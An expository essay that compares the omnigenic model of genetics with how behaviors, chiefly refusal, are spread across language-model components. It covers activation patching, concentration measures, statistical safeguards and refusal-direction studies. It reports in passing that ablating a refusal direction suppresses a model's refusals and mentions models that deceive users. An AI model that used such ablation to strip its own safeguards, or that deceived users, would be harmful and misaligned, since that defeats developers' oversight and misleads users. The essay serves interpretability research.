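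Nearly all the heritability is indirect if the same peripheral genes regulate many core genes and push the trait the same way through each. Liu and colleagues think this likely, but the data they cite are less clear. Among the 10% of gene pairs with the most strongly correlated activity in blood, the average genetic correlation was 0.12, which would be more than enough to make nearly all the heritability indirect. But across all pairs, positive and negative genetic correlations were about equally common, and these would cancel unless core genes are unusual or the signs of their effects happen to match. The 70% figure therefore has much better support than "nearly all".

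Cholesterol is a good example because biochemists already know many of the genes that control it directly. Ten genes cause single-gene disorders of LDL ("bad") cholesterol, and seven of them lie within the 57 regions that a genome-wide study linked to LDL levels. Together, though, those regions explain only about 20% of the heritability. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that 54% of the genome's million-letter stretches contribute to extreme lipid levels.

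A peripheral gene can also have a large effect if it changes the activity of many core genes in a coordinated way. Liu and colleagues call such a gene a "peripheral master regulator". Their examples include *KLF14*, where one variant changes the activity of 385 other genes in fat tissue and affects the risk of type 2 diabetes.

### Do core genes exist?

The geneticist Naomi Wray and her colleagues replied in 2018 that researchers had no good grounds for assuming core genes exist and should follow the data on each disease. Quanta Magazine's *Theory Suggests That All Genes Affect Every Complex Trait* reports her view that the idea of a small set of core genes is misleading for most complex diseases, because the illness may come from disturbances in countless places combined with the environment. She does accept the distinction for Huntington's disease, which is caused by a defect in one gene,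 while other genes influence how early it starts. The geneticist David Goldstein also doubted that diseases must work through core genes. He still took from the model an important warning that a gene with a weak association may be a poor place to look for a treatment.

Boyle and colleagues had raised much of this themselves. They suggested three definitions of a core gene. Under the formal one, once we know the variants and activity of all the core genes, the variants and activity of the peripheral genes no longer matter for the trait. Less formally, core genes might be those whose loss has the strongest effect, or those whose link to the disease biologists can explain. These definitions can pick out different genes. The researchers also allowed that some diseases may have no core genes, and that the overall state of the cell may determine the risk instead.

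The gene *PCSK9* shows how much the definitions can differ. It is an important target for cholesterol drugs, but Liu and colleagues concede that it is peripheral by their strict definition, because its protein regulates another gene's product, the LDL receptor, by breaking it down. Conversely, identifying a core gene doesn't guarantee a treatment. In a later book chapter, Wray notes that researchers identified the Huntington's gene and several comparable ones about two decades ago, but few new treatments have followed.

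Reviewers of *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* called the omnigenic hypothesis vague and untested. The criticism was fair, because a claim that nearly every gene has some tiny effect is hard to refute. More recent studies have tested parts of the hypothesis by switching genes off or increasing their activity.

Ratajczak, Heinig and Falter-Braun (2025), in *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits*, tested whether core genes respond as a group. They chose 693 core genes for ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease. Known single-gene disorders with matching symptoms supplied 379 of them, and a machine-learning model predicted the rest. The researchers then used existing data from a cell line in which thousands of genes had been turned down one at a time. About a third of these perturbations changed the average expression of the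 core genes differently from that of the peripheral genes. Almost none had such an effect when the researchers replaced the core genes with random genes or with genes that genome-wide studies had linked to the disease.

This is some evidence for the coordinated regulation that Liu and colleagues need. But the study measured gene activity, not disease, so we don't know whether the shifts add up or cancel in a patient. Perturbing a core gene moved the core set about as often as perturbing a peripheral gene did, so the influence doesn't run only from the periphery inward. The prediction model also used gene activity and network connections to choose core genes, so it may have selected genes that respond to almost anything. The rate was similar in two cell lines from other tissues. Ratajczak and colleagues think this reflects a general property of core genes, but it could also result from how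 the model chose them.

*Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits* (Ota, Spence and colleagues, 2025) got closer to the trait itself. It used an earlier experiment that turned down every active gene, one per cell, in a leukemia cell line resembling red blood cell precursors, and compared the results with data on people who carry a broken copy of each gene. If turning a gene down reduces the activity of *HBA1*, a hemoglobin gene, then people with a broken copy of that gene should have less hemoglobin per red cell. The two effects correlated across 9,498 genes. Of the ten genes with the largest effects on the trait, seven had a detectable effect on *HBA1*, all in the predicted direction. Traits unrelated to red blood cells showed no such correlation. This is good evidence that many genes affect the trait by regulating a core gene, at least for a simple trait with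 a well-matched cell line.

Ota and colleagues also found that a gene can track a process without contributing to it. Genes that regulate autophagy, in which a cell breaks down its own parts, affected hemoglobin levels, but genes whose activity rises and falls with autophagy had no effect on average. These genes seem to reflect autophagy without being part of how it affects hemoglobin. Similarly, an interpretability researcher who finds a feature that is active whenever a model refuses has to consider that the feature may not contribute to the refusal.

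*Discovering root causal genes with high-throughput perturbations* describes one version of a rival model, in which a few genes at the far upstream end of the network affect many others. Nearly every gene then correlates with the disease, although only those few have large causal effects of their own. Both this model and the omnigenic model predict correlations almost everywhere. Likewise, thousands of components in a language model might be more active when it refuses, even if one early component determines whether it refuses.

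### Direct and mediated effects in the residual stream

In a transformer, we can separate direct from indirect effects exactly. Let $d$ be the direction for some behavior, such as refusal, and let $s = d \cdot x$ be its strength at the layer and position where we choose to read it. Now replace the output of component $k$ and run the model again. The residual stream is a sum, so the change in $s$ is the sum of the changes in all the contributions:

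$$\underbrace{\Delta s}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{d \cdot \Delta c_k}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \text{ after } k} d \cdot \Delta c_i}_{\text{mediated}}$$

The components that write along $d$ correspond to core genes, and components further upstream act through them. Suppose an attention head adds 2 units of refusal, and a later MLP adds 3 units when it responds to the head's output but only 1 otherwise. Removing the head lowers refusal by 4 units, 2 directly and 2 through the MLP. The formula holds however nonlinear the MLP is, because we measure the change in the MLP's output by running the model rather than predicting it.

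*Successor Heads* (2023), a study of attention heads that produce the next item in a sequence, explains how to measure a head's direct and mediated effects. Researchers find the total effect by replacing the head's output where it enters the residual stream, so that later components respond to the change. They find the direct effect by leaving the run unchanged until the end, then subtracting the head's output and adding the replacement. The difference between the two results is the mediated effect. Biologists can't separate these effects as easily. According to *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling*, standard analyses of gene perturbations capture only total effects, and researchers need a further model to infer which genes act on each other directly.

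A transformer rescales the final vector before turning it into probabilities, so changing one contribution slightly alters the weight of all the others. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) dealt with this complication in *The Hydra Effect* by holding the scale at its normal value when they computed direct effects.

They measured both kinds of effect for each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model that was completing factual statements. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct one. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. Instead, later layers partly compensated for the removed layer, so the mediated effect worked against the direct one. Genes in the omnigenic model can also have opposing effects, but that opposition arises mostly by chance.

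Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measured individual mediated routes. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that mattered far more than the rest. Giving these neurons the values they would have for the opposite statement cut the model's preference for the right answer by 53–57%. The researchers then varied the strength $\lambda$ of the true-or-false signal in those neurons, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the opposite signal), and measured how much each later part $r$ contributed to the answer:

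$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the part's contribution that doesn't depend on those neurons, and $\gamma_r$ is how much of their signal reaches the answer through it. Of the 81 later parts the researchers tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those had a negative slope, meaning they normally work against the main neurons. This proportion may not be typical, because the researchers tested only parts whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood.

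Ahmad and colleagues call the one or two main neurons the "core". These neurons are core in the sense that changing them has a large effect, but under the formal definition they may be partly peripheral, since some of their signal reaches the answer through later neurons. As with *PCSK9*, the large effect may be what matters to a model's developers.

Genes divide into core and peripheral more cleanly than components do. Every earlier component writes into the vector at the position where we read $s$, and almost any vector overlaps slightly with any direction. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector's overlap with $d$ is typically about 1/64 of its length. No component at that position has a direct effect of exactly zero, so we have to separate core from peripheral components by setting a threshold on the size of that effect.

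Whether an MLP is core or peripheral depends more sharply on token position. Suppose that a prompt asks how to build a bomb, and we measure refusal at the last token. An MLP working at the word "bomb" can't write to the last token, so it can affect refusal only through attention heads that carry its information forward. The same MLP also runs at the last token, where it can be core because it may write along $d$ directly.

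The condition from Liu and colleagues also applies to transformers. Across many prompts, the variance of $s$ is the sum of the variances of the individual writes plus the covariances between them. If fifty components all respond to one upstream signal that a request is harmful, their writes rise and fall together, and the covariances may account for most of the variance. Refusal would then look spread across the components that write it, even though most of its variation came from a single upstream source.

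### A test for core components

The formal definition that Boyle and colleagues suggested translates into an experiment with activation patching. No published study seems to have run it in this form, so it is a proposal and not an established method. Choose a prompt A that the model refuses, a closely matched prompt B that it answers, and a set $K$ of components that might be the core. Then:

1. Run the model on A. Save the outputs of the components in $K$, and record a refusal score $R_A$, such as how much more probable a refusal is than an answer.
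2. Run A again with the outputs of all components outside $K$ replaced by their outputs on B. Let the components in $K$ respond freely, and record the score $R_{\text{free}}$.
3. Repeat the second step, but hold the components in $K$ at their saved outputs. Record the score $R_{\text{held}}$.

The fraction of the effect that gets past $K$ is

$$L(K) = \frac{|R_{\text{held}} - R_A|}{|R_{\text{free}} - R_A|}$$

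If $L$ is near 0, the rest of the network has little effect once we fix $K$, and $K$ meets the definition of a core. If $L$ is near 1, most of the influence bypasses $K$, as it would if $K$ were a feature that merely accompanies refusal, like the genes that track autophagy.

The whole network passes this test trivially, so the useful result is the size of the smallest set that passes. Researchers could start with the components that write most strongly along the refusal direction and add more until $L$ falls below, say, 0.1. Refusal has a core if ten heads are enough, but if it takes half the network, refusal may be like the diseases that Boyle and colleagues thought might have no core genes. Researchers should choose $K$ on one group of prompts, test it on another, and compare it with random sets of the same size.

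The score should be the model's behavior, not the strength of the direction. If we used $d \cdot x$ as the score, $L$ would only measure how much the components outside $K$ write along $d$, which the sum already gives us. It would miss any route to refusal that bypasses the direction. The results could also be misleading, because the third step combines outputs from two different prompts and may put the model in a state it would never normally reach.

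### Where the parallel breaks

Mutations arise without regard to what a trait needs, but gradient descent, the procedure that trains a language model, changes every weight for a common purpose. It computes how the training error $E$ varies with each weight, $g_i = \partial E / \partial w_i$, and moves each weight a small step the other way. For a small enough step size $\eta$, the change in error is about

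$$\Delta E \approx -\eta \sum_i g_i^2$$

Every term has the same sign. If 10,000 small effects of similar size have random signs, as Liu and colleagues assume for most peripheral variants, their sum is typically about 100 times the size of one effect. If they all have the same sign, the sum is 10,000 times the size of one effect. Training could therefore produce a strong behavior from individually tiny changes, with much less cancellation than in genetics. This only shows that a spread-out behavior is possible, since training can also concentrate its changes where the gradients are largest.

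Training has no counterpart to natural selection against large effects, and this difference matters most for components far upstream. Liu and colleagues expect selection to be especially strong on master regulators, because a variant there disturbs many traits at once, so genome-wide studies probably understate how much these genes matter. Nothing would make ablation understate the importance of an upstream component in the same way. The closest thing in training to such selection is dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and so penalizes dependence on any one of them. The model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, but its later layers still compensated for ablations. The 100-to-1 argument therefore gives no estimate of how much of a model's refusal comes from peripheral components.

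The omnigenic model is also too easy to confirm in a transformer. Removing an early MLP that the rest of the network relies on may make the transformer produce nonsense. It would then no longer refuse requests, so the MLP would count as a cause of refusal. By the same reasoning, the MLP would count as a cause of deception, arithmetic and French grammar. A researcher who counted every such component would conclude that every behavior is omnigenic.

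Geneticists can use inactive DNA as a check, since DNA that is inactive in the relevant tissue should contribute nothing to the trait. An ordinary transformer has no idle parts to compare against because every head and MLP runs on every token. Researchers need control behaviors instead, such as answering simple factual questions or following a formatting instruction. If removing a component lowers both the refusal rate and factual accuracy by 30 percentage points, we learn little about refusal. The component is a much better candidate for a specific role in refusal if the refusal rate falls by the same amount but factual accuracy falls by only one point.

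A change in a control can also be informative. When Ota and colleagues extended their comparison to all the genes active in their blood-cell line, they found unexpected correlations with body mass index and with a growth-related protein in the blood. The likely explanation was a set of cell-division genes that many tissues share. In a language model, a component that affects both refusal and formatting may likewise be part of a general mechanism for following instructions.

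The directions of the effects help separate these cases. Liu and colleagues predict that variants will often affect two unrelated traits, but that the direction of the effect on one trait won't predict the direction on the other. Traits with shared or co-regulated core genes can instead show matching or consistently opposite effects. Researchers could measure how removing each component affects refusal and, say, flattery, and check whether the effects correlate. They would first have to subtract the effect on control behaviors, because general damage lowers all behaviors at once and would make any two look related.

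## How to measure whether a behavior is concentrated or spread out

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and it is a standard test case for finding circuits. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for the circuit in 15,840 ways, using only settings that published software already offered. The settings differed in how the search worked, what replaced a removed part, how to score the result and when to stop. Of these searches, 7,561 produced a circuit. The most common result, at 41%, was a distributed circuit mainly in the early layers. The next most common, at 28%, was a sparse circuit mainly in the late layers.

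The model has 32,491 connections between components, and each circuit was a subset of them. More than 2,000 searches returned circuits of 10 connections, and more than 2,000 others returned circuits of 10,000. We can't infer from the percentages how likely the behavior is to be spread out, because they depend on which settings Mahale included and which of those produced a circuit. The study also covers only one small model and one task. Still, a competent researcher could have arrived at either answer. We can't say whether a behavior is concentrated until we decide which parts to count, which effect to measure, and how much of that effect a "few" parts must account for.

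### Which parts to count

Suppose a model refuses whenever its residual stream moves far enough along one direction. If we count directions, refusal has one part. A sparse autoencoder might describe the same movement with a few dozen features, such as one for weapons and another for apologies. Thousands of weights may help produce it. All three counts can be correct. The number of directions matters to a developer who wants to monitor refusal, but the number of weights matters more for editing it.

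Many language models have an attention head that attends mostly to the previous token. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) examined a model in which several other heads also did this to a lesser degree, so the behavior looked spread out across heads. The paper then split the layer's weight matrices into simpler pieces, each of which can span several heads, and found that two of these pieces together produced the behavior. Removing one of them nearly eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly or moderately, while removing other pieces of the same matrix made no distinguishable difference.

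A behavior can look concentrated simply because researchers chose the unit to fit it. If fine-tuning makes a model refuse more often, we could count the whole change in its weights as one part, but then any behavior would be perfectly concentrated. A direction that researchers compute from the difference between refused and answered prompts has a milder form of this problem, since they chose it to separate those prompts. The count is informative only if researchers fix the unit without looking at the behavior, or show that a unit they found on some prompts also works on new ones.

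Geneticists have less freedom in choosing which unit to count because DNA comes in letters. Yengo and colleagues count thousands of variants associated with height, and thousands of segments that contain them. In a language model, the choice of unit can change the count from one to thousands.

### Which effect to measure

A set of components can be sufficient for a behavior, necessary for it, or merely correlated with it. For sufficiency, researchers usually measure how much of the behavior a patch restores. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses

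$$R = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{altered}}}{g_{\text{original}} - g_{\text{altered}}}$$

where $g$ is how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John". The three scores come from the original sentence, an altered version, and the altered version with activations patched in from the original. A value of 0 means the patch restored nothing and 1 means it restored everything. In GPT-2 small, patching just three attention heads gave 0.964.

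This result means that three heads carry nearly all of the difference between the two versions of the sentence. They don't perform the task alone, because the rest of the network was still running and was needed, for example, to detect that the sentence calls for a name. If we disabled everything except those three heads, the model would probably fail.

To test how necessary each component is, researchers remove components one at a time and measure how much of the behavior disappears. These losses need not add up to 100%. If a behavior requires three consecutive steps, each in a different component, removing any one component destroys the behavior, so the three losses add up to 300%. If components can replace one another, the total can be far below 100%.

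The measured effect of removing a part also depends on what replaces its activations. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, studied indirect object identification and a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. They replaced activations with ones from similar prompts, such as the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1973. For both tasks, removing the published circuit this way did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen when they replaced activations with zeros, so the circuit's apparent necessity came at least partly from the replacement values.

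Mahale's results are consistent with this. The combination of removal method and replacement prompts accounted for about 79% of the variation in circuit size, measured on a logarithmic scale. The number of searches that found a circuit meeting the cut-off depended on the score. It was 3,947 of 3,960 when Mahale scored circuits by how much the behavior degraded without them, but only 877 when the score was how well the circuit worked on its own.

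Correlation is the easiest to measure, since researchers only have to record activations while the model runs, but it is also the weakest evidence about causes. For example, some genes track autophagy without contributing to hemoglobin levels.

### How few is "few"?

*Genome-wide analyses identify 30 loci associated with obsessive–compulsive disorder* (Strom, Gerring et al., 2025) compared 53,660 people who have the disorder with about two million who don't. The researchers found 30 loci that passed the significance threshold, and estimated that about 11,500 variants account for 90% of the heritability due to common variants. Neither number is wrong, but the first depends on the size of the study and the second on the choice of 90%.

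We can avoid choosing a cut-off by reporting a whole curve. Rank the components by their individual effects, then change the top one, the top two, and so on. The concentration curve is

$$C(k) = \frac{\text{effect of the top } k \text{ components together}}{\text{effect of all components together}}$$

The curve for a concentrated behavior rises steeply and then flattens. If all components matter equally and their effects add up, the curve is a straight line.

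*Representations in Motion* (2026) reports a steep curve. The researchers patched attention heads one at a time, ranked them by their effect on the model's answer, and then patched the top 1 to 30 together. A handful of heads in the middle layers recovered most of the effect, while the same number of random heads recovered almost none. In Asiaee's experiment, the curve is nearly flat from three heads onward. Three heads restored 0.964 of the behavior, seven restored 0.959, and 13 restored 0.972, so a measured curve doesn't have to rise at every step.

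The curve also depends on how researchers choose the top components. A head that looks unimportant alone may matter in combination with others, so the ten heads that rank highest individually may not be the best set of ten. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ranking heads individually with choosing them jointly on tests of gender bias. Choosing them jointly produced a larger effect at every set size and in every model. A curve from individual rankings can therefore make a behavior look more spread out than it is. Researchers should also draw the curve using prompts that weren't used for the ranking, because the top components in any ranking are there partly by chance.

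### The effective number of components

It is sometimes convenient to reduce the curve to one number. If $e_i$ is the effect of component $i$, the effective number of components is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i e_i\right)^2}{\sum_i e_i^2}$$

If $n$ components have equal effects and the rest have none, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is $n$. If one component dominates, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is close to 1, however many others have tiny effects.

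O'Connor and colleagues use a measure of the same form for genetic variants. Their $e_i$ is the heritability that a variant explains, which is its squared effect. They multiply the result by 3 so that it equals the number of variants when effects follow a bell curve. Simple counts of variants with nonzero effects are less reliable, and two earlier sets of such counts for the same traits had a correlation of only 0.20.

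The effective number still depends on which unit we choose. A random direction in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions is one part if we count directions, but its effective number is about 1,365 if we count the stream's coordinates and let $e_i$ be each coordinate's share of the direction's squared length.

The formula can also fail when some effects are negative. If two components each add 1 unit of refusal and a third subtracts 1, the result is $1^2/3$, or a third of a component, which makes no sense. McGrath and colleagues and Ahmad and colleagues both found that components that work against a behavior are common, so researchers should use absolute values or report positive and negative effects separately.

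### A worked example

Imagine two models with 1,000 components each, and scale the effects so that they add up to 1. In model A, ten components have an effect of 0.08 each, and the other 990 share the remaining 0.2. In model B, every component has an effect of 0.001. The effective numbers are

$$N_A = \frac{1}{10 \times 0.08^2 + 990 \times (0.2/990)^2} \approx 16, \qquad N_B = \frac{1}{1000 \times 0.001^2} = 1000$$

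Now suppose researchers test every component in both models. The measured effect of removing a component varies between prompts with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.3. To allow for 1,000 tests, they divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by 1,000, and they want an 80% chance of detecting a component that really matters. The number of prompts they need for an effect $e$ is about

$$n = \left(\frac{(4.06 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{e}\right)^2$$

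The value 4.06 comes from the strict threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of components | about 16 | 1,000 |
| Share of the behavior lost with the top 10 | 80% | 1% |
| Components needed to reach 80% of the effect | 10 | 800 |
| Components needed to reach 90% of the effect | 505 | 900 |
| Prompts needed to detect one of the largest components | about 340 | about 2.2 million |

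Even in model A, the answer is 10 components or 505 depending on whether "most" means 80% or 90%.

With 340 prompts, researchers would find about eight of the ten large components in A and almost certainly none in B. If a component in B passed the threshold by luck, its measured effect would be at least 0.066, or 66 times its true value. Reporting only significant results would then make B look concentrated, like A.

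Researchers could still tell the two models apart without identifying any individual component. They would remove 100 components at random, measure the loss, and repeat with other random sets. In B the loss is always 10%. In A it is about 2% if the set contains none of the large components, 10% if it contains one and 18% if it contains two. Thirty sets with 200 prompts each would be enough to see the difference. This would take 6,000 runs of the model, compared with 2.2 billion to test all the components of B individually. Geneticists similarly estimated heritability from all variants together before they could identify most of them.

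All of this assumes that components act independently and that removing ten of them has the same effect as the sum of their separate effects. Correlated components and backups can make this assumption badly wrong, and removing 100 components at once may break the model. The prompts must also be independent. A thousand sentences from one template contain less information than a thousand unrelated ones, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different templates activate distinct circuits.

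The figure of 2.2 million prompts depends heavily on the assumption that tiny effects are as noisy as large ones. This is reasonable if researchers only record whether or not the model refused each prompt. But they can also run the same prompt with and without a component and compare a continuous score, such as the probability of a refusal. If a small component's effect on that score varies by only 0.003 between prompts, about 220 prompts are enough. Geneticists can't compare the same person with and without a genetic variant, so small effects should be much easier to find in models than in people.

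### What one model needs and what varies between models

Better statistics can't solve a deeper problem with the comparison to genetics. A component can be vital to every model and still explain none of the differences between them, just as a vital gene that is identical in every human explains none of the differences between people.

For independent components, the variance that component $i$ explains across a population of models is simply the variance of its contribution $c_i$:

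$$\text{share explained} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(c_i)}{\sum_j \operatorname{Var}(c_j)}$$

The average size of $c_i$ doesn't appear in the formula. A component that adds 5 units of refusal in every model therefore explains none of the variation between models, while one that adds anywhere from 0 to 1 unit may explain all of it. O'Connor and colleagues conclude that for most complex traits, the genes with the most critical biological effects often aren't the ones with the strongest common-variant associations. They attribute this to natural selection. Language models don't undergo natural selection, but a similar mismatch could arise in them, because if a model can't learn to refuse without some component, every model that refuses will have it.

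Both kinds of result would be useful to developers, who need to know what a model depends on when they inspect it before release, and what differs between two versions when they want to explain why one deceives users more. Neuroscientists divide their work in a similar way. *Population Neuroscience 3.0* (2022) suggests that large population studies should publish libraries of effects, like those from genome-wide studies, for researchers who study mechanisms in a few individuals.

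A true association study of models would need many models whose parts correspond. Models trained from different random starting points are the most obvious candidates, but neuron 512 in one has no particular relation to neuron 512 in another. Swapping two neurons in an MLP, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't even change what the network does. *MLDS* (2021), a collection of thousands of small trained networks, notes that two networks with the same training and similar performance may have vastly different weights. Even so, the paper reports that a network's weights can be used to identify the dataset it was trained on.

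*Hyper-Representations* (2024) comes closer to what we would need. It trained populations of networks and tested whether those with similar weights also behaved similarly. Differences in behavior were roughly proportional to differences in weights only among networks whose weights were close. Matching up the neurons first generally made the relation stronger. But the experiment compared whole networks, so it couldn't identify which components were responsible for a difference in behavior.

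Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, avoid the matching problem because each neuron stays in the same position. However, comparing checkpoints is like measuring one person at many ages. Almost everything changes during training, so thousands of components would correlate with refusal just because both increased over time.

Fine-tuned versions of a single base model seem the best models to compare. Their neurons correspond, and their weights stay fairly close together, as in the models where *Hyper-Representations* found a simple relation between weights and behavior. Fine-tunes from the same developer may share training data and other practices, much as people from the same region share both genes and diets. Model researchers have an advantage over geneticists here because they can assign training data to fine-tunes at random. But a round of fine-tuning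 changes many weights together, so their associations with behavior would be hard to separate, as they are for neighboring genetic variants.

The number of models needed depends on how concentrated the behavior is. With the same threshold and 80% chance of detection as before, finding a component that explains a share $q$ of the variance takes roughly $24/q$ models. That is about 300 fine-tunes if ten components explain 8% each, and about 24,000 if 1,000 components explain 0.1% each. The smaller study is realistic for small models, and if it clearly found nothing, that would already be some evidence that the differences are spread out.

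### Guarding against false findings

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis of the time. The analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs. These spots matched by chance, because the researchers had tested so many without correcting for the number of tests.

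Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem and some harder ones. They replaced the weights of BERT, an older language model, with random numbers. A probe on its activations could still predict better than chance whether a film review was positive. A random network has learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations contain a scrambled version of the review's words, which the probe can learn from.

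Their remedy is to run the same analysis on many random networks and count how often these do at least as well as the trained one. If $r$ of $B$ random networks do, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + r}{B + 1}$$

Méloux and colleagues compared the real BERT with 20 random versions. Probes for sentiment did much better than random guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The test was rather weak, because with 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05, so a layer had to beat all 20 to be significant. The effects for sentiment also grew in the later layers, though none reached significance. Still, the comparison shows that random guessing is the wrong baseline for a probe.

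The usual control for claims about location is a random set of components of the same size. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) calls this common practice and averages over ten random sets. Ten sets are enough for a rough average but too few for a formal test, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/11.

A set of components can also beat random sets while accounting for little of the behavior. Suppose that in a third model the top ten components account for 4% of a behavior and the average ten account for 1%. The top ten would clearly beat the random sets, even though 96% of the behavior lies elsewhere. Comparing a set with random ones can show that it is special, but we need the concentration curve to learn whether the behavior is concentrated. Mahale's circuits also beat chance in this limited sense. Among circuits of equal size, two searches disagreed about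 the description 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits.

Scanning many components requires the same correction that genome-wide studies use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) compared 24,576 SAE features between sentences that GPT-2 small completed correctly and those it got wrong. At the usual threshold, about 1,200 features would have looked significant by chance. The researchers chose a strict correction that limits the chance of even one false finding, because a person would then interpret each significant feature.

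A milder correction limits the expected share of false findings instead. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) applied it to 95 tests on models of cell data, and 63 remained significant. The researchers also had to decide which tests to correct together, and 12 of the 17 main conclusions stayed the same under three ways of grouping them. For a behavior like model B's, the milder correction is probably the better choice, since the strict one would discard nearly all the real effects.

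Corrections of this kind can't help if the result depends on which prompts the researchers wrote. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends drawing new samples of prompts and checking how much the circuit changes. If it changes a lot, the components' effects vary widely from prompt to prompt, and their averages are unreliable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* tests this by drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and measuring how many connections each pair of the resulting circuits shares. Its proposed search method finds circuits that are more stable than those from a popular alternative and match the model's behavior about equally well.

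Researchers can also stop too early. If they check the result after every batch of prompts and stop once it looks good, an ordinary confidence interval is too narrow. Asiaee uses intervals that stay valid however often researchers check. These can require few prompts when the effect is consistent. With one type of interval, 102 prompts were enough to establish that 13 heads restore at least 90% of the behavior in GPT-2 small, while a cruder type needed 1,875.

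*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for setting numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that a claim can clearly fail. Candidate-gene researchers rarely did this, and their field suffered for it. In the study, preset thresholds exposed a problem with attribution patching, a fast method that estimates the effect of a patch without running it. Near the end of training, its estimates were negatively correlated with the effects measured by running the patches.

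Shi and colleagues applied several of these safeguards to six published circuits. Two came from networks that researchers had built by hand to perform a known computation, and four came from trained transformers. They tested whether each circuit performs as well as the full model, whether the rest of the model retains any information about the task once the circuit is removed, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary connections. The hand-built circuits passed all three tests. Of the two circuits from trained toy models, one for continuing repeated text passed two tests and one for completing Python documentation passed one. The two circuits from GPT-2 small passed none.

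Those two circuits still matched the full model's behavior significantly better than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections. But the researchers could remove about 20% of the connections from the circuit for indirect object identification, and about half from the one for later years, with little effect on how well the circuits matched the model. Counting the connections in a published circuit can therefore make a behavior look more spread out than it is.

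## Where refusal sits in a language model

Researchers have mapped refusal more often than any other safety-relevant behavior. Much of this work starts from a 2024 finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues. As Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) summarize in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, a single direction in the residual stream strongly mediated refusal in every model Arditi's group studied. Removing the direction suppressed refusal, and adding it made the models refuse even harmless requests.

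Researchers usually compute the refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Many components could write along this single direction, just as many genetic variants affect height, which is also a single number. We therefore still have to ask how many components do.

The direction also matters more in some models than in others. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that one direction accounted for almost all of the refusal behavior in the open models OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, but only about half of it in Llama-3.1-8B.

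Researchers disagree about how simple refusal is, even where a direction works well. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) summarize the range of claims in *Faithfulness to Refusal*. One group finds a single direction, another finds several independent ones, and a third reports that a single MLP neuron can be sufficient. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the groups count different units and because finding one sufficient part doesn't rule out others.

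A model seems to acquire most of its refusal direction late in training. Using published copies of OLMo-3 from many stages of training, Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal direction in the finished assistant with the corresponding direction in the base model. The cosine between them (1 for identical directions, about 0 for unrelated ones) was only 0.155. This is about twice the value from a matched chance comparison, so the base model had at most a weak precursor, which stayed weak throughout the last stage of pretraining. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) cite contrary evidence from earlier work, in which base models already refused many requests and assistant training seemed to strengthen this tendency. Both results may be right, since a base model could refuse through a somewhat different mechanism.

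### Which components write the direction

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, looked for the parts of a model that write the direction into the stream. They used four open models with 2 to 24 billion parameters. In each, they chose the layer where intervening on the direction had the largest effect, then listed every earlier component that writes to the stream: the token's initial vector, and each earlier layer's MLP and attention heads, with the heads in a layer counted as one component. This gave 27 to 39 components per model.

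They then looked for a small set of components that was sufficient, meaning that intervening on only those components' outputs changed refusal about as much as intervening on the whole stream. They couldn't test every possible set, because even 27 components form more than 130 million, so they started with every component and repeatedly dropped the one that seemed to matter least. As a check, they also measured the effect of the dropped components.

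| Model | Size of the sufficient set | Share of upstream components | Effect of the set | Effect of all the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 27 | 48% | 88% | 2% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 11 of 29 | 38% | 97% | 3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 10 of 35 | 29% | 101% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 of 39 | 28% | 91% | 35% |

In Gemma and Phi, the excluded components have almost no effect, so the search separated the components that matter from those that don't. In Qwen, the excluded components keep more than a third of the full effect. The figures for Qwen's selected and excluded components add up to 126%, which means the two groups can produce some of the same effect.

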